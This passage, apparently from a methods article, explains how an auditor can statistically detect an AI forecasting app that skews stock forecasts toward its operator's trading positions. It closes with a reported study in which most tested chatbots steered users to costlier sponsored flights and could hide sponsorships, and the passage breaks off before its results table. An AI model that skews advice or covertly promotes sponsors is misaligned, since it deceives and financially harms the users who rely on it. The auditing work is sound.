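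The best control is to compare selling and buying days within the same short period. The auditor can give each quarter its own intercept in the regression, so that *b* depends only on changes in exposure within a quarter. A slow-moving error affects both kinds of day almost equally and mostly drops out. If the operator switches sides on one day in 20, adding these intercepts raises the data needed from 39 years to 53. A quarter in which the operator never switches adds nothing to the estimate of *b*. For an operator that rarely changes sides, the auditor needs a different comparison, such as forecasts of the same stock by firms with no position in it.

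Another check is whether anyone could have corrected the bias at the time. Eva and Winkler applied it to published claims that economic forecasters make predictable errors. At each date, they estimated the supposed bias from past data only, corrected the next forecast for it and compared the squared errors with and without the correction. Most of the claimed biases were unstable, and correcting for them often made the forecasts worse. A few passed the check, including an average bias in professional forecasts of interest rates.

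A lasting skew should eventually pass this check, while a temporary error after a break should fail it. The check is very slow for a small skew, though, because a correction estimated from *n* past days adds an error with variance σ²/*n*, so it improves forecasts on average only when *n* exceeds σ²/*b*². The auditor would wait more than six years for a skew of 5 basis points, and nearly 18 for 3 basis points, before beginning to collect evidence that the correction helps. A skew that the operator applies only occasionally can also fail the check, so failure doesn't clear the operator.

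An auditor can also leave out a learning period after each break. She should choose its length in advance and date the break from outside events, such as a merger or a change in trading rules. Otherwise she could remove whichever months spoil the result she expects. Even a well-chosen exclusion could remove the months when the skew is largest, because an operator with shares to unload may have the most to gain from a skew just after bad news.

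### A skew that comes and goes

A brokerage might tilt its forecasts only while it has a large block of shares to sell. Suppose it adds 20 basis points on 10% of days and is honest the rest of the time. The average skew is then 2 basis points, and detecting it from the full-sample average takes about 61,800 trading days, or 245 years. But an auditor who knows which days are skewed needs only 618 of them, which would accumulate over 6,180 trading days, or about 25 years.

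In general, if she knows which days are skewed, the required sample shrinks in proportion to their share of all days. Here that share is a tenth, so she needs a tenth as many days. Even if her list contains every skewed day and an equal number of unskewed days, she needs only about 12,400 days in total. She should draw up the list before she looks at the errors, for instance by taking all days on which trading records show a position above some size.

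Without such a list, a test on the full-sample average can have even less power than the formula implies. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the Diebold-Mariano test can lose power when the average difference between two forecasters changes over time. One reason is that long runs of days with skewed or honest forecasts look like persistent noise and inflate the estimated long-run variance. The inflation is slight for a small skew in stock forecasts, about 5% in a ten-year audit with one year of 20 basis point skew and a bandwidth of 66 days.

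### Fluctuation tests

If the skewed days form an unbroken run, the auditor can search for it. *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (Giacomini and Rossi, 2010) introduced the fluctuation test to compare two forecasters whose relative accuracy may change. The test calculates the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a fixed-length window, moves the window forward one day at a time and compares the largest absolute value with a threshold. The paper's one-time reversal test checks for a single point at which the better forecaster changes.

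Rossi and Sekhposyan adapted the idea to a single forecaster's errors. An auditor can apply their fluctuation rationality test to the operator's exposure as follows:

1. She chooses a window length in advance, such as 10% of the audit.
2. In the first window, she regresses the forecast errors on exposure with an intercept, divides the coefficient on *p* by its standard error and squares the result.
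3. She moves the window forward one day and repeats the calculation until she reaches the end of the record.
4. She takes the largest squared result and compares it with the test's critical value.

An auditor who has searched many windows needs a higher critical value than she would for a single test. For a 5% test with one coefficient, it is 11.83 when the window covers 10% of the record, 8.14 when it covers half and 5.47 when it covers 90%. The square roots are 3.44, 2.85 and 2.34, compared with 1.96 for a single two-sided test. These values apply to a completed record, so she needs different ones if she repeats the test as new forecasts arrive.

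Searching is much cheaper than averaging everything if the skew really does come in one run. These are the days needed to detect 20 basis points on 10% of days with 80% power, counting only the window that best covers the run:

| What the auditor knows | Days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly which days to examine | 6,180 | 25 |
| That the skew is one run, with a window of the same length | 18,300 | 73 |
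| That the skew is one run, with a window twice as long | 33,500 | 133 |
| Nothing, so she averages all days | 61,800 | 245 |

If the skewed days are scattered evenly, every window has the same 2 basis point average as the full record. The search then has a higher threshold and less data in each window, so it is much worse at detecting the skew than the simple average.

Rossi and Sekhposyan's simulations show the same trade-off with about 100 forecasts and windows of 60. They added a shift to a series with random shocks of standard deviation 1 and recorded how often each test detected the resulting bias in the forecasts:

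| Shift in the series | Traditional test | Fluctuation test |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5, changing to −0.5 partway through | 2.8% | 14.8% |
| None at first, then +1 | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| +0.5 throughout | 55.4% | 35.9% |

The traditional test is nearly useless when the bias changes sign, and the fluctuation test is only somewhat better. When the bias is constant, the fluctuation test's search reduces power by more than a third. The shifts are also very large by the standards of an audit, since half a standard deviation on the brokerage's stock would be 100 basis points a day.

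Rossi and Sekhposyan applied both tests to the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts from 1968 to 2008. The traditional test found no significant failure, because periods when the forecasts were too high offset periods when they were too low. The fluctuation test, with a window of 15 years, found significant failures at every horizon. A window of about six years also picked up the low forecasts of the 1970s. Rossi and Sekhposyan recommend checking several window lengths, but their critical values account only for the search over dates, so an auditor who tries three lengths has to correct for running three tests.

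*Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) proposes standard tests for a change in the average at an unknown date instead. These don't require a fixed window, but they detect only changes, so they would miss a skew that lasts for the whole audit. The auditor should apply any of these methods to the forecast errors, not the market's history. As Rossi points out in a survey of forecasting in unstable conditions, a model's parameters can change without affecting its accuracy, and vice versa.

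In a significant window, the forecast errors moved with the operator's exposure, but a model that was still learning about a break may have produced this pattern without any skew toward the operator. That is unlikely for a single stock, because the estimated skew in a one-year window covering a tenth of the audit must exceed about 43 basis points to be significant, far more than slow learning would plausibly produce. Combining many stocks, whose errors are correlated, reduces the noise and lowers the threshold, so the errors from slow learning can be large enough to exceed it. The auditor should then check whether the operator's exposure changed sign during the window and, if it did, whether the apparent skew changed direction with it.

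## Pooling across assets and users

An audit of one stock takes decades because each day gives only one forecast error. An app that covers 500 stocks gives 500 errors a day, and if they were independent, the auditor could detect a skew of 3 basis points in 55 trading days. But the errors are not independent, because stocks tend to rise and fall together. When the whole market drops 2%, a brokerage that is selling all 500 stocks will seem to have made nearly all of its forecasts too high.

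### What each extra stock adds

Suppose the operator has the same exposure to *N* stocks, each error has variance σ², and any two errors on the same day have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains *N* terms for the individual errors and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the sum = *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ² / *N*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

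Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, derive the same formula for studies of how one event moves many stocks. An average of *K* independent errors would have a variance of σ²/*K*, so a day of forecasts is worth this many independent observations:

*K* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

As the number of stocks *N* grows, the equivalent number of independent observations *K* approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. When ρ is 0.25, the limit is 4 a day. Ten stocks are equivalent to 3.1 independent observations a day, and 500 to 3.98.

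The minimum detectable skew shrinks with the square root of *K*. These are the values in basis points after one year:

| Number of stocks | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 50 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 15.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 15.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| No limit | 15.7 | 3.1 | 0 |

Once the auditor has 500 stocks, adding another 4,500 helps almost nothing unless the errors are very nearly independent. Lowering the correlation between errors from 0.25 to 0.01 helps far more, cutting the time needed to detect a skew of 3 basis points with 500 stocks from 27 years to about 16 months.

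### Removing market and sector movements

A correlation of 0.25 is realistic for large US companies. For 2013 to 2018, *Large-Scale Streaming Portfolio Optimization with Pauli Correlation Encoding* (2026) reports an average daily correlation of 0.278 among 300 stocks in the S&P 500 and 0.230 among a broader set of 1,601 stocks. For 5,000 stocks from 2021 through 2023, the average was 0.166. In *The Common Factor in Idiosyncratic Volatility* (2014), Herskovic, Kelly and colleagues found an average of 0.13 across US stocks from 1926 to 2010, with some years above 0.40. Even at 0.13, a day of forecasts can't provide more information than about eight independent observations.

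Most of this correlation comes from factors, which are movements that many stocks share, such as those of the whole market or of one industry. The auditor can remove them from the forecast errors:

1. Using the year before the audit, she estimates each stock's beta, the amount it usually moves when the market moves by 1%. She estimates its sensitivity to its sector in the same regression.
2. On each day of the audit, she multiplies these sensitivities by the actual market and sector returns.
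3. She subtracts the result from the stock's forecast error, then signs and averages what is left as before.

Suppose the brokerage's stock has a beta of 1.2 and falls by 130 basis points on a day when the market falls by 100. The app had forecast a gain of 9, so the error is −139. The market accounts for −120 of that, which leaves −19. The remaining error still includes the skew of 5 basis points, because subtracting the market's effect changes the return but not the forecast.

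In one test, Herskovic and colleagues removed the five statistical factors that best explained each year's stock returns. The average correlation between stocks' remaining returns was typically below 0.002 and never above 0.009. A typical stock's volatility fell by only 11%. Removing factors therefore does little for an audit of one stock, but it helps a pooled audit because the remaining noise mostly cancels when averaged across companies. At a correlation of 0.002, an auditor can detect a skew of 2.0 basis points from a year of forecasts on 500 stocks.

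That average covers thousands of companies in unrelated businesses, but companies in the same business still move together. In samples of 50 US electronics companies, Kolari and Pynnönen found an average correlation of 0.077 before removing the market's movements and 0.033 afterwards. *Dynamic Factor Correlation Model* (2025) removed eight factors, including two for sectors, from the returns of 12 stocks. The remaining correlation averaged 0.012 between sectors but 0.348 between different subindustries of information technology. Twelve stocks is a tiny sample, but larger ones have the same pattern. *Identifying and exploiting alpha in linear asset pricing models* (2024) removed three factors from 1,168 stocks, and the average size of the remaining correlations was about ten times as large within groups of related stocks as outside them. *A Balanced Parametrization of Correlation Matrices*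 (2026) removed six factors from 1,765 stocks over 15 years, and 32% of the pairs still had a statistically significant correlation, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance.

The benefit of pooling thus depends on which stocks the operator has an interest in. Suppose there are ten industries of 50 companies each, with a correlation of 0.033 within each industry and none between industries. If the operator has an interest in all ten industries, with the same exposure to every company within an industry, the minimum detectable skew after a year is 2.3 basis points. If the operator has an interest in only one industry, the minimum is 7.2 basis points, and adding more companies from that industry could never bring it below 5.7.

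Errors in the betas matter only when they are in the same direction. If some betas are too high and others too low, the leftover market movements largely cancel. If every beta were too low by 0.2, the leftover movements would create a correlation of about 0.013 between stocks.

If the operator is selling every stock all year, the auditor must also account for the return that investors expect from the market as a whole. An honest forecast includes this expected return, but subtracting the market's actual return from each stock's actual return removes it from the results. If the expected return is 3 basis points a day, an honest operator will appear to have a skew of 3. The auditor has to add the expected return back, but any value from 2 to 4 basis points a day, or roughly 5% to 10% a year, is defensible. Her estimate of the skew is therefore uncertain by about 1 basis point, however many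 stocks she pools.

### When the operator buys some stocks and sells others

When the operator is buying some stocks and selling others, the market's movements can cancel without using betas. A market fall counts in the operator's favor for the stocks it is selling and against it for the stocks it is buying. If the two groups are the same size and the fall hits every stock equally, its effect drops out of the average.

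If *P* is the average exposure across stocks on a given day, the variance of that day's average signed miss is

σ² × [(1 − ρ) / *N* + ρ*P*²]

Adding stocks reduces only the first term. The second is the common shock, which vanishes when *P* is zero. It grows quickly as the operator becomes one-sided, but the auditor can remove it by giving each day its own intercept in the regression. She is then comparing the stocks the operator is selling with those it is buying on the same day. These are the minimum detectable skews, in basis points, after one year with 500 stocks and ρ at 0.25:

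| Share of stocks the operator is selling | Plain average of signed misses | With an intercept for each day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 12.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 15.7 | No estimate possible |

The daily intercepts also absorb any general optimism and any error that all the forecasts share after a regime shift. But they absorb a real skew too if the operator takes the same side of every stock on a given day and switches sides from day to day. In that case, the auditor has to rely on factor removal.

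The table understates the minimum detectable skew if the stocks on the two sides react differently to the market. Suppose the operator sells technology stocks with an average beta of 1.3 and buys an equal number of utilities with an average beta of 0.7. When the market rises by 100 basis points, the technology stocks rise about 60 basis points more than the utilities, and half of that gap enters the estimate. The minimum detectable skew then rises from 1.2 to about 4.9 basis points. Removing market and sector movements first and then adding the daily intercepts fixes most of this problem.

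### Standard errors that allow for shared shocks

A single value of ρ is good enough for planning an audit, but to test the results, the auditor needs a standard error that reflects how the forecast errors actually moved together. If she treats forecasts on 500 stocks as independent when the true correlation is 0.25, she will accuse 44% of honest operators instead of the intended 5%. At a correlation of 0.01, she will still accuse 25%. Kolari and Pynnönen calculated that for 100 companies with a correlation of 0.05, a one-sided 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis about 25% of the time, and a two-sided test more than 40%.

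The simplest remedy is to cluster the standard errors by date. For a plain average, the auditor subtracts the overall average from each signed miss and adds up the results for each day. She then squares each day's total, adds up the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of forecasts. When errors on the same day move together, the daily totals are large and so is the standard error. She doesn't have to specify which stocks are related, but she must assume that the days are independent.

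Petersen's *Estimating Standard Errors in Finance Panel Data Sets* (2005; published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2009) simulated 500 companies over ten years to measure what happens when researchers ignore this dependence. When half of the variation in both the explanatory variable and the errors came from shocks common to each year, the true standard error was eleven times the ordinary estimate, and 81% of the results were falsely significant at the 1% level. When either the variable or the errors had no common component, the ordinary standard errors were correct. For an auditor, this means that shared shocks don't distort the ordinary standard errors if the operator's exposures are unrelated across stocks within a day.

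Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few dates. In simulations where common shocks made up a quarter of the variation, they were 27% too small with five dates, 3% with 40 and 1% with 100. A year of daily forecasts has 252 dates, which is plenty, but an audit of quarterly forecasts over five years has only 20.

Fama and MacBeth devised another method in 1973 for errors that are related within a date. In an audit, it works as follows:

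1. For each day, the auditor calculates half the gap between the average errors on the stocks the operator is buying and those it is selling. This is an estimate of *b* from that day alone.
2. She averages the daily estimates over the audit.
3. She divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of days to get the standard error.

This has the same effect as giving each day its own intercept. It requires stocks on both sides every day and, like clustering by date, assumes that one day's estimate is unrelated to the next day's.

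That assumption fails for overlapping forecasts, such as 20-day forecasts published daily. Driscoll-Kraay standard errors deal with both problems. They combine the errors within each day, as clustering does, and then apply the weighted autocovariances used for a single stock to the resulting daily series. *Robust standard errors for panel regressions with cross-sectional dependence* (Hoechle, 2007) found in simulations that these standard errors were well calibrated when units were related to each other.

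A forecasting model can also be wrong about a particular company for a whole year. Suppose these lasting mistakes have a standard deviation of 10 basis points and are unrelated to the operator, which keeps the same side of each stock all year. In a balanced audit of 500 stocks, they raise the true standard error from 0.49 to 0.66 basis points. More days don't reduce this part of the noise. Standard errors clustered by date don't include it, so the test flags 11% of honest operators instead of 5%. The Fama-MacBeth method omits it too. Petersen discusses adding the variance clustered by company to the variance clustered by date, then subtracting the variance that treats all observations as independent, since both of the others include it. This method needs a fair number of both companies and dates. With 100 of each, it gave the right rate of false positives, but with only ten of either, 5%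 of results were significant at the 1% level.

The correction can also overturn a result in real data. Petersen re-estimated how well a company's book value relative to its market price predicts its stock return. With ordinary standard errors, the estimate was 7.2 standard errors from zero. With clustering by month, it was 1.9, just short of significance. The regression already had an intercept for every month, so an auditor who uses daily intercepts should still cluster by date.

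### Testing a single day

An auditor may want to test only the day on which the brokerage sold most of its shares. She then has 500 forecast errors from a single day, so she can't measure how much the result varies between days.

In *Past is Prologue* (2024), Cohn, Johnson and colleagues tested how often this goes wrong. For each day from 1991 to 2021, they regressed US stock returns on company characteristics such as size. A typical characteristic was significant at the 1% level on more than 20% of days, because news often affects large companies differently from small ones. Clustering by industry or location usually left the figure above 10%. If the brokerage is mostly selling small-company stocks, any news that hurts small companies will look like a skew.

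They solve this by comparing the day's estimate with estimates made the same way on earlier days. This brought the false positive rate close to the intended level when they compared the day's estimate with the actual spread of earlier ones. A *t*-test at the 1% level still rejected on 2 to 4% of days because the daily estimates have heavy tails.

The drawback is low power. Even with 500 stocks, a balanced mix of exposures and perfect cancellation of the market's movements, a single day of data can reveal only a skew of about 19 basis points or more. Cohn and colleagues improve on this with generalized least squares, which gives less weight to stocks whose errors move together. It detected a small effect 1.2 to 2.9 times as often as their basic version. Kolari and Pynnönen are more skeptical of such weighting because it requires estimating a very large number of correlations, and earlier studies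 found that errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefits.

### A thousand users

Suppose 1,000 customers all see a forecast of 9 basis points for the same stock. If the stock falls by 130 basis points, the auditor gets 1,000 errors of −139, but they are all copies of one error. In the pooling formula, ρ is 1, so *K* = 1,000 / (1 + 999) = 1. If she treated the customers as independent over a year, her standard error would be 32 times too small, and she would accuse 48% of honest operators.

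Small differences between users' forecasts hardly change this. If the model adds random variation with a standard deviation of 10 basis points to each answer, averaging over users removes that variation but leaves the 200 basis points of market noise. More users help mainly when they follow different stocks. A thousand users who each follow 20 stocks may together cover all 500.

The situation is very different if the operator tailors the forecast to each user's position. Suppose the brokerage earns a commission on every trade. It gains when non-owners of the stock expect a rise, because they might buy, and when owners expect a fall, because they might sell. Its exposure is +1 for non-owners and −1 for owners. If the honest forecast is 4 and the skew is 5, the brokerage shows 9 to non-owners and −1 to owners.

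The auditor can now compare the two groups on the same evening. Each customer's error is tomorrow's return minus the forecast, and the return is the same for everyone, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's average error from the other's. Half the gap between the groups is 5 basis points, and the only remaining noise is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the customers' positions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 basis points, about 25 customers are enough to detect the skew with 80% power, compared with 9,892 days when testing forecasts for a single stock against its returns. This is one of several comparisons that don't need the realized return.

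She should check that the two groups asked the same question at the same time. Owners may check the app more often after bad news, or phrase their questions more anxiously, and a language model's answer can change with the wording. Even in a fair comparison, a skew aimed at only a few users can go undetected because averaging over everyone else dilutes it.

Comparing owners with non-owners also can't detect a skew that everyone receives. If the brokerage shows a forecast of 9 to all its customers because it is selling its own shares, the gap between the two groups is zero. The auditor still has to test that skew against returns, with one observation per stock per day.

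### When the skew differs between stocks

Pooling estimates the average skew, which can be small even when some forecasts are badly skewed. Suppose the operator adds 10 basis points to its forecasts for 50 stocks and leaves the other 450 alone, so the average skew is 1 basis point. With a remaining correlation of 0.01, the auditor would need nearly 12 years of data to detect the skew using all 500 stocks, but only 74 days if she knew which 50 to test.

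Averaging also understates the harm. A customer's loss grows with the square of the skew, so this pattern costs followers ten times as much across the 500 stocks as a skew of 1 basis point on every stock would.

The trading records should show which stocks are most likely to be skewed. Before examining any errors, the auditor could sort the stocks into ten groups of 50 by the size of the operator's position and test each group at the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall false positive rate within 5%. If the 50 skewed stocks are the ones with the largest positions, she needs 139 days of data. If they are spread evenly over the groups, each group has the same 1 basis point average skew as the full set, so grouping doesn't reduce the number of days she needs.

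She could also replace the +1 and −1 in the regression with the dollar value of each position. This works well when the skew grows with the size of the position, but a few huge holdings and their noise can dominate the result.

A joint test is useful when the skew might help the operator in one group and appear to hurt it in another, so that the overall average is near zero. In *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020) test whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average and, separately, whether they are equally accurate in every one of several groups. The tests allow for dependence between units. They applied a test of the first kind to economic growth forecasts by the OECD and the IMF, where errors for different countries are related much as errors for different stocks are. An auditor can run the same kinds of test on signed misses instead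 of differences in accuracy.

### Who can pool the data

Individual users are the least able to detect a skew. Someone who follows 20 stocks sees only those forecasts and doesn't know the operator's exposure. She might guess its direction from public disclosures, but these are often out of date. If she guesses correctly on 75% of days, her estimate averages 0.75*b* − 0.25*b*, which is half the true skew *b*, so she needs four times as much data as she would if she knew the exposure.

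Users could share their records through a data cooperative, an organization that collects and analyzes data on its members' behalf. This would cover many stocks and let users compare the forecasts different people saw on the same evening, but it wouldn't reveal the operator's positions. The cooperative should also record every forecast automatically when it appears. If members sent in only the forecasts that had turned out too high, those forecasts would be about 160 basis points too high on average even if the operator were honest, and pooling more of them wouldn't correct the bias.

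A platform that displays other companies' forecasts already has the log for all its users, and it could require suppliers to report their positions as a condition of appearing there. A platform that is itself the operator has all the data needed for the test but little reason to publish an unfavorable result. A regulator with the power to demand both forecasts and trading records can run the full test if the operator kept the forecasts exactly as customers saw them.

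These are the minimum detectable skews after a year if each of them removes market and sector movements, a correlation of 0.01 remains, and the operator takes the same side of every stock on a given day:

| Who runs the audit | Stocks | Operator's exposure | Minimum detectable skew (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single user | 20 | Guessed, right on 75% of days | 15.3 |
| Data cooperative | 500 | Guessed, right on 75% of days | 6.9 |
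| Platform or regulator with trading records | 500 | Known | 3.4 |

The cooperative could halve its figure by obtaining the operator's trading records, whereas recruiting enough members to cover 5,000 stocks would lower it only to 6.3.

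## Comparing forecasts with each other to remove return noise

Pooling 500 stocks shortens an audit, but the auditor is still looking for a skew of 3 basis points in returns that vary by 200. She can avoid nearly all of that noise by comparing the operator's forecast with another forecast of the same return. Suppose the app shows a gain of 9 basis points for tomorrow and an independent forecaster expects 2. She can measure the gap of 7 basis points tonight, and tomorrow's return won't affect it.

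The auditor multiplies each gap by the operator's exposure and averages the results, as she did with forecast errors. The noise now comes from honest disagreement between the forecasters instead of from the market. If their disagreements have a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the usual sample-size formula gives

with returns: 6.18 × 200² / 3² ≈ 27,500 forecasts

with a reference forecast: 6.18 × 20² / 3² ≈ 275 forecasts

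The noise is a tenth as large, so the sample is a hundredth as large.

### Why forecasts vary less than returns

Researchers usually grade return forecasts by their out-of-sample R², which they calculate on data the model did not use for training. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) gives the standard formula:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of the historical average)

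An R² of 1% means that the forecasts' squared errors are 1% smaller than those from always predicting the past average. If the forecasts are also well calibrated (neither too extreme nor too close to the average), R² is roughly the variance of the forecasts divided by the variance of the returns. At an R² of 1%, the standard deviation of the forecasts is therefore about a tenth of that of the returns, which is 20 basis points for the brokerage's stock.

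*Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports that R² for stock return forecasts is generally below 1%. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) cites Campbell and Thompson's finding that an R² as low as 1% can still bring investors meaningful gains.

The best-known figures for single stocks come from Gu, Kelly and Xiu's *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), which the asset manager Mirova summarizes. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) reports higher values for industry portfolios, and *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) does so for annual returns, both of which are easier to predict. The last two columns below are calculations. The final column assumes two equally good forecasters whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, so the difference between their forecasts varies as much as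 each forecast does.

| What the model predicts | R² | Forecast variation as a share of return variation | Sample shrinks by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly stock returns, linear models | 0.26% | 5% | 385 |
| Monthly stock returns, trees and neural networks | 0.33–0.40% | 6% | 250–300 |
| Monthly returns on 17 industry portfolios | 4.1% | 20% | 24 |
| Annual stock returns | 7.6–10.5% | 28–32% | 10–13 |

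A reference forecast therefore saves the most data where returns are hardest to predict. The R² values are rough. The method that produced the 4.1% had an R² of −1.9% in the recession around the Gulf War and 11.5% in the 2001 recession.

In the earlier examples, the honest expectations for daily returns have a standard deviation of 4 basis points, which corresponds to an R² of 0.04%. Two such forecasts would typically differ by less than 6 basis points even if they were unrelated, so 20 basis points leaves plenty of room for model error.

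The auditor could need more forecasts if her reference is a noisier AI model. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, tested forecasts of daily stock returns. On US stocks, CatBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, had an R² between −0.25% and −0.03%. Chronos, a large model pre-trained on general time series, had an R² of −46.86% when given five days of past returns and −1.37% when given 512 days. If the five-day version's forecasts were unrelated to returns, they varied about 68% as much as the returns did, or 137 basis points on the brokerage's stock. With that version as her reference, the auditor would need about 12,900 forecasts to detect a skew of 3 basis points. With the 512-day version, she would need about 380.

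### An independent benchmark forecaster

Another company's forecasts, or a model the auditor runs herself, can serve as a benchmark for the forecasts that customers actually saw. Two honest forecasters may differ in general optimism, so she again fits a regression with an intercept:

operator's forecast − benchmark forecast = *c* + *b* × *p* + disagreement

The figure of 275 days applies if each day's disagreement between the model and the benchmark is independent of the last. In practice, a model that forecasts a higher return than the benchmark for a stock today will probably do so tomorrow. If the correlation between one day's disagreement and the next is 0.9 and the operator stays on one side of the market, the auditor needs 19 times as many days, or about 21 years for a single stock. Testing more stocks helps, but the benchmark's errors may be correlated across them. Barendse and Cheng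 show that errors in estimated return forecasts don't necessarily become negligible in a large set of assets when the predictors have common features.

Because honest disagreement tends to persist from one day to the next, she can cancel most of it by comparing the gap between the forecasts just before and after the operator changes sides. If the brokerage goes from buying a stock to selling it overnight, a skew of 3 basis points raises the gap by 6. Half the change in the gap estimates the skew with a standard deviation of only 4.5 basis points, so about 15 independent switches are enough to detect it. This works only if the skew follows the position promptly and the benchmark reacts to the same news as the operator's model.

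A benchmark that uses too little information can make an honest operator look skewed. The benchmark with the least noise is a constant forecast of zero, which would leave only the operator's own variation of 4 basis points as noise. But suppose an honest operator holds the stocks its model expects to rise and bets against the others. Its forecasts are then above the benchmark whenever *p* is +1 and below it whenever *p* is −1, so the average signed gap is 3.2 basis points even though the forecasts are right on average. Collecting more data doesn't remove this error, though it can make up for the noise in a noisy benchmark.

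She needs returns to determine whether such a gap reflects better information or a skew, and distinguishing them at this size takes about 24,000 stock-days. She should compare the gap with the return without subtracting the benchmark from the return. If she subtracts it from both the forecast and the return, the benchmark's errors enter both differences and make them correlated. Ni, Medda and Okhrati (2026) examine a related problem with rankings in *When a High Score Is an Illusion*. In an experiment with no genuine association, tests that used the same reference observations for forecasts and outcomes rejected the hypothesis of no association in 402 of 1,000 panels, compared with 41 when the reference observations were separate.

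The benchmark may be skewed in the same direction as the operator's forecasts. If its supplier holds similar positions, or both companies rent the same skewed model, some or all of the skew cancels out of the gap between the two forecasts. The auditor needs four times as many forecasts, about 1,100, if half of the skew cancels, and no sample is large enough if all of it does. Sharing a model also makes the two forecasts agree more closely, so the audit looks more precise even though it is less able to detect the skew.

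An AI benchmark that doesn't share the operator's interests can still err in a direction that favors the operator's positions. If the benchmark extrapolates recent price rises and the brokerage is selling recent winners, the benchmark's forecasts for those stocks will be too high and may hide the skew. Further training corrects this error better than instructions do. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, telling a model to behave like a rational investor slightly strengthened its extrapolation, and warning it against extrapolating only reduced the error, while further training on realized returns corrected it. An auditor who builds her own benchmark can train it the same way, using returns from before the audit.

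### Different users on the same evening

When an operator tailors forecasts to its customers, the auditor can compare one customer's forecast with another's, as she did earlier with a stock's owners and non-owners. If answers again vary by 10 basis points because of customers' wording, their profiles and the model's own randomness, she needs about 70 customers, split into two equal groups, to detect a skew of 3 basis points.

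The weakness of this comparison is that a model may adjust to its user without serving the operator. In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had twelve models read 3,575 annual and quarterly company reports and give each report two scores from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish), one adapted to the user and one meant to be a neutral reading of the evidence. Giving the model a role, such as short seller or risk manager, shifted the supposedly neutral score by 0.20 on average across the four roles in their main comparison. Individual models' averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.40.

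They then attributed the short seller's outlook to the user instead of the model. This removed between 51% and 87% of the effect, depending on the model. Because some of the effect remained, a model told that a customer is a cautious owner may give her a lower forecast than it gives a hopeful buyer, even if the brokerage has nothing to gain. To separate this effect from a skew toward the operator, the auditor has to keep the customer the same and change only the operator's interest.

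### Paired queries

In a paired query, the auditor asks the same model the same question twice and changes only the operator's stated interest. In one version, the brokerage might be selling the stock to customers, and in the other, buying it from them. Her estimate of *b* is half the difference between the two forecasts. The subtraction removes the honest expectation, any general optimism and the model's assessment of the company.

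The only remaining noise comes from the model's randomness and any variation in the skew. If each answer varies by 10 basis points from one attempt to the next, detecting a skew of 3 basis points takes about 35 pairs. That is 70 answers, the same number as in the comparison of customers, but differences between customers can no longer explain the result.

| Comparison | What the auditor averages | Main source of noise | Assumed standard deviation (basis points) | Needed to detect a skew of 3 |
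|---|---|---|---|---|
| With returns | Signed miss | Market surprises | 200 | 27,500 forecasts |
| With a benchmark | Signed gap between forecasts | Honest disagreement | 20 | 275 forecasts |
| Between users | Half the gap between groups | Wording, profiles and randomness | 10 per answer | 70 customers |
| Paired queries | Half the difference within a pair | Randomness | 10 per answer | 35 pairs |

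These standard deviations are assumptions, and the auditor should replace them with values from a small pilot study. She should also spread the pairs over many stocks, because rounding can hide the skew on a single stock. If the model rounds to the nearest 10 basis points, a skew of 3 turns an honest 4 into 7 or 1, which the app displays as 10 or 0. But it turns an honest 0 into 3 or −3, which the app displays as 0 either way, so even a thousand pairs on that stock would not reveal the skew.

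Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, used paired prompts to have GPT-4o-mini score the sentiment of companies' earnings call transcripts. One prompt included an extra sentence disclosing that the score would later help predict stock returns. That sentence changed the scores and made them better at predicting returns before October 2023, when the model's training data ended. The advantage disappeared after that date. The experiment doesn't measure *b*, because the sentence disclosed a purpose rather than an operator's position. It does suggest that auditors should ask about dates after the model's training data ends, since forecasts for earlier dates may draw on outcomes in that data.

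### Sponsored flights

The most thorough controlled test of whether models favor a company's interest concerns advertising rather than investing. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list seven ways a chatbot can favor its operator over its user. It can recommend a costlier sponsored product, interrupt a purchase to offer one, praise it unfairly, hide the sponsorship, hide a drawback, promote a service instead of doing the task, or promote something harmful. They tested 23 models from seven families: Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama.

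In most of the tests, the model worked for a flight-booking website and was instructed to favor three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. The model was given one sponsored flight, priced between 1,200 and 1,500, and one unsponsored flight, priced between 500 and 699. The researchers drew the sponsors at random from a list of airlines in every trial, so that a model's preference for a particular airline could not be mistaken for a preference for sponsors. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

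When the user asked for a recommendation, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the user had already picked the cheaper flight, and the researchers recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored one anyway and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship. In a third, a user short of money asked for help, and the model had instructions to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". These are average rates for five of the models:

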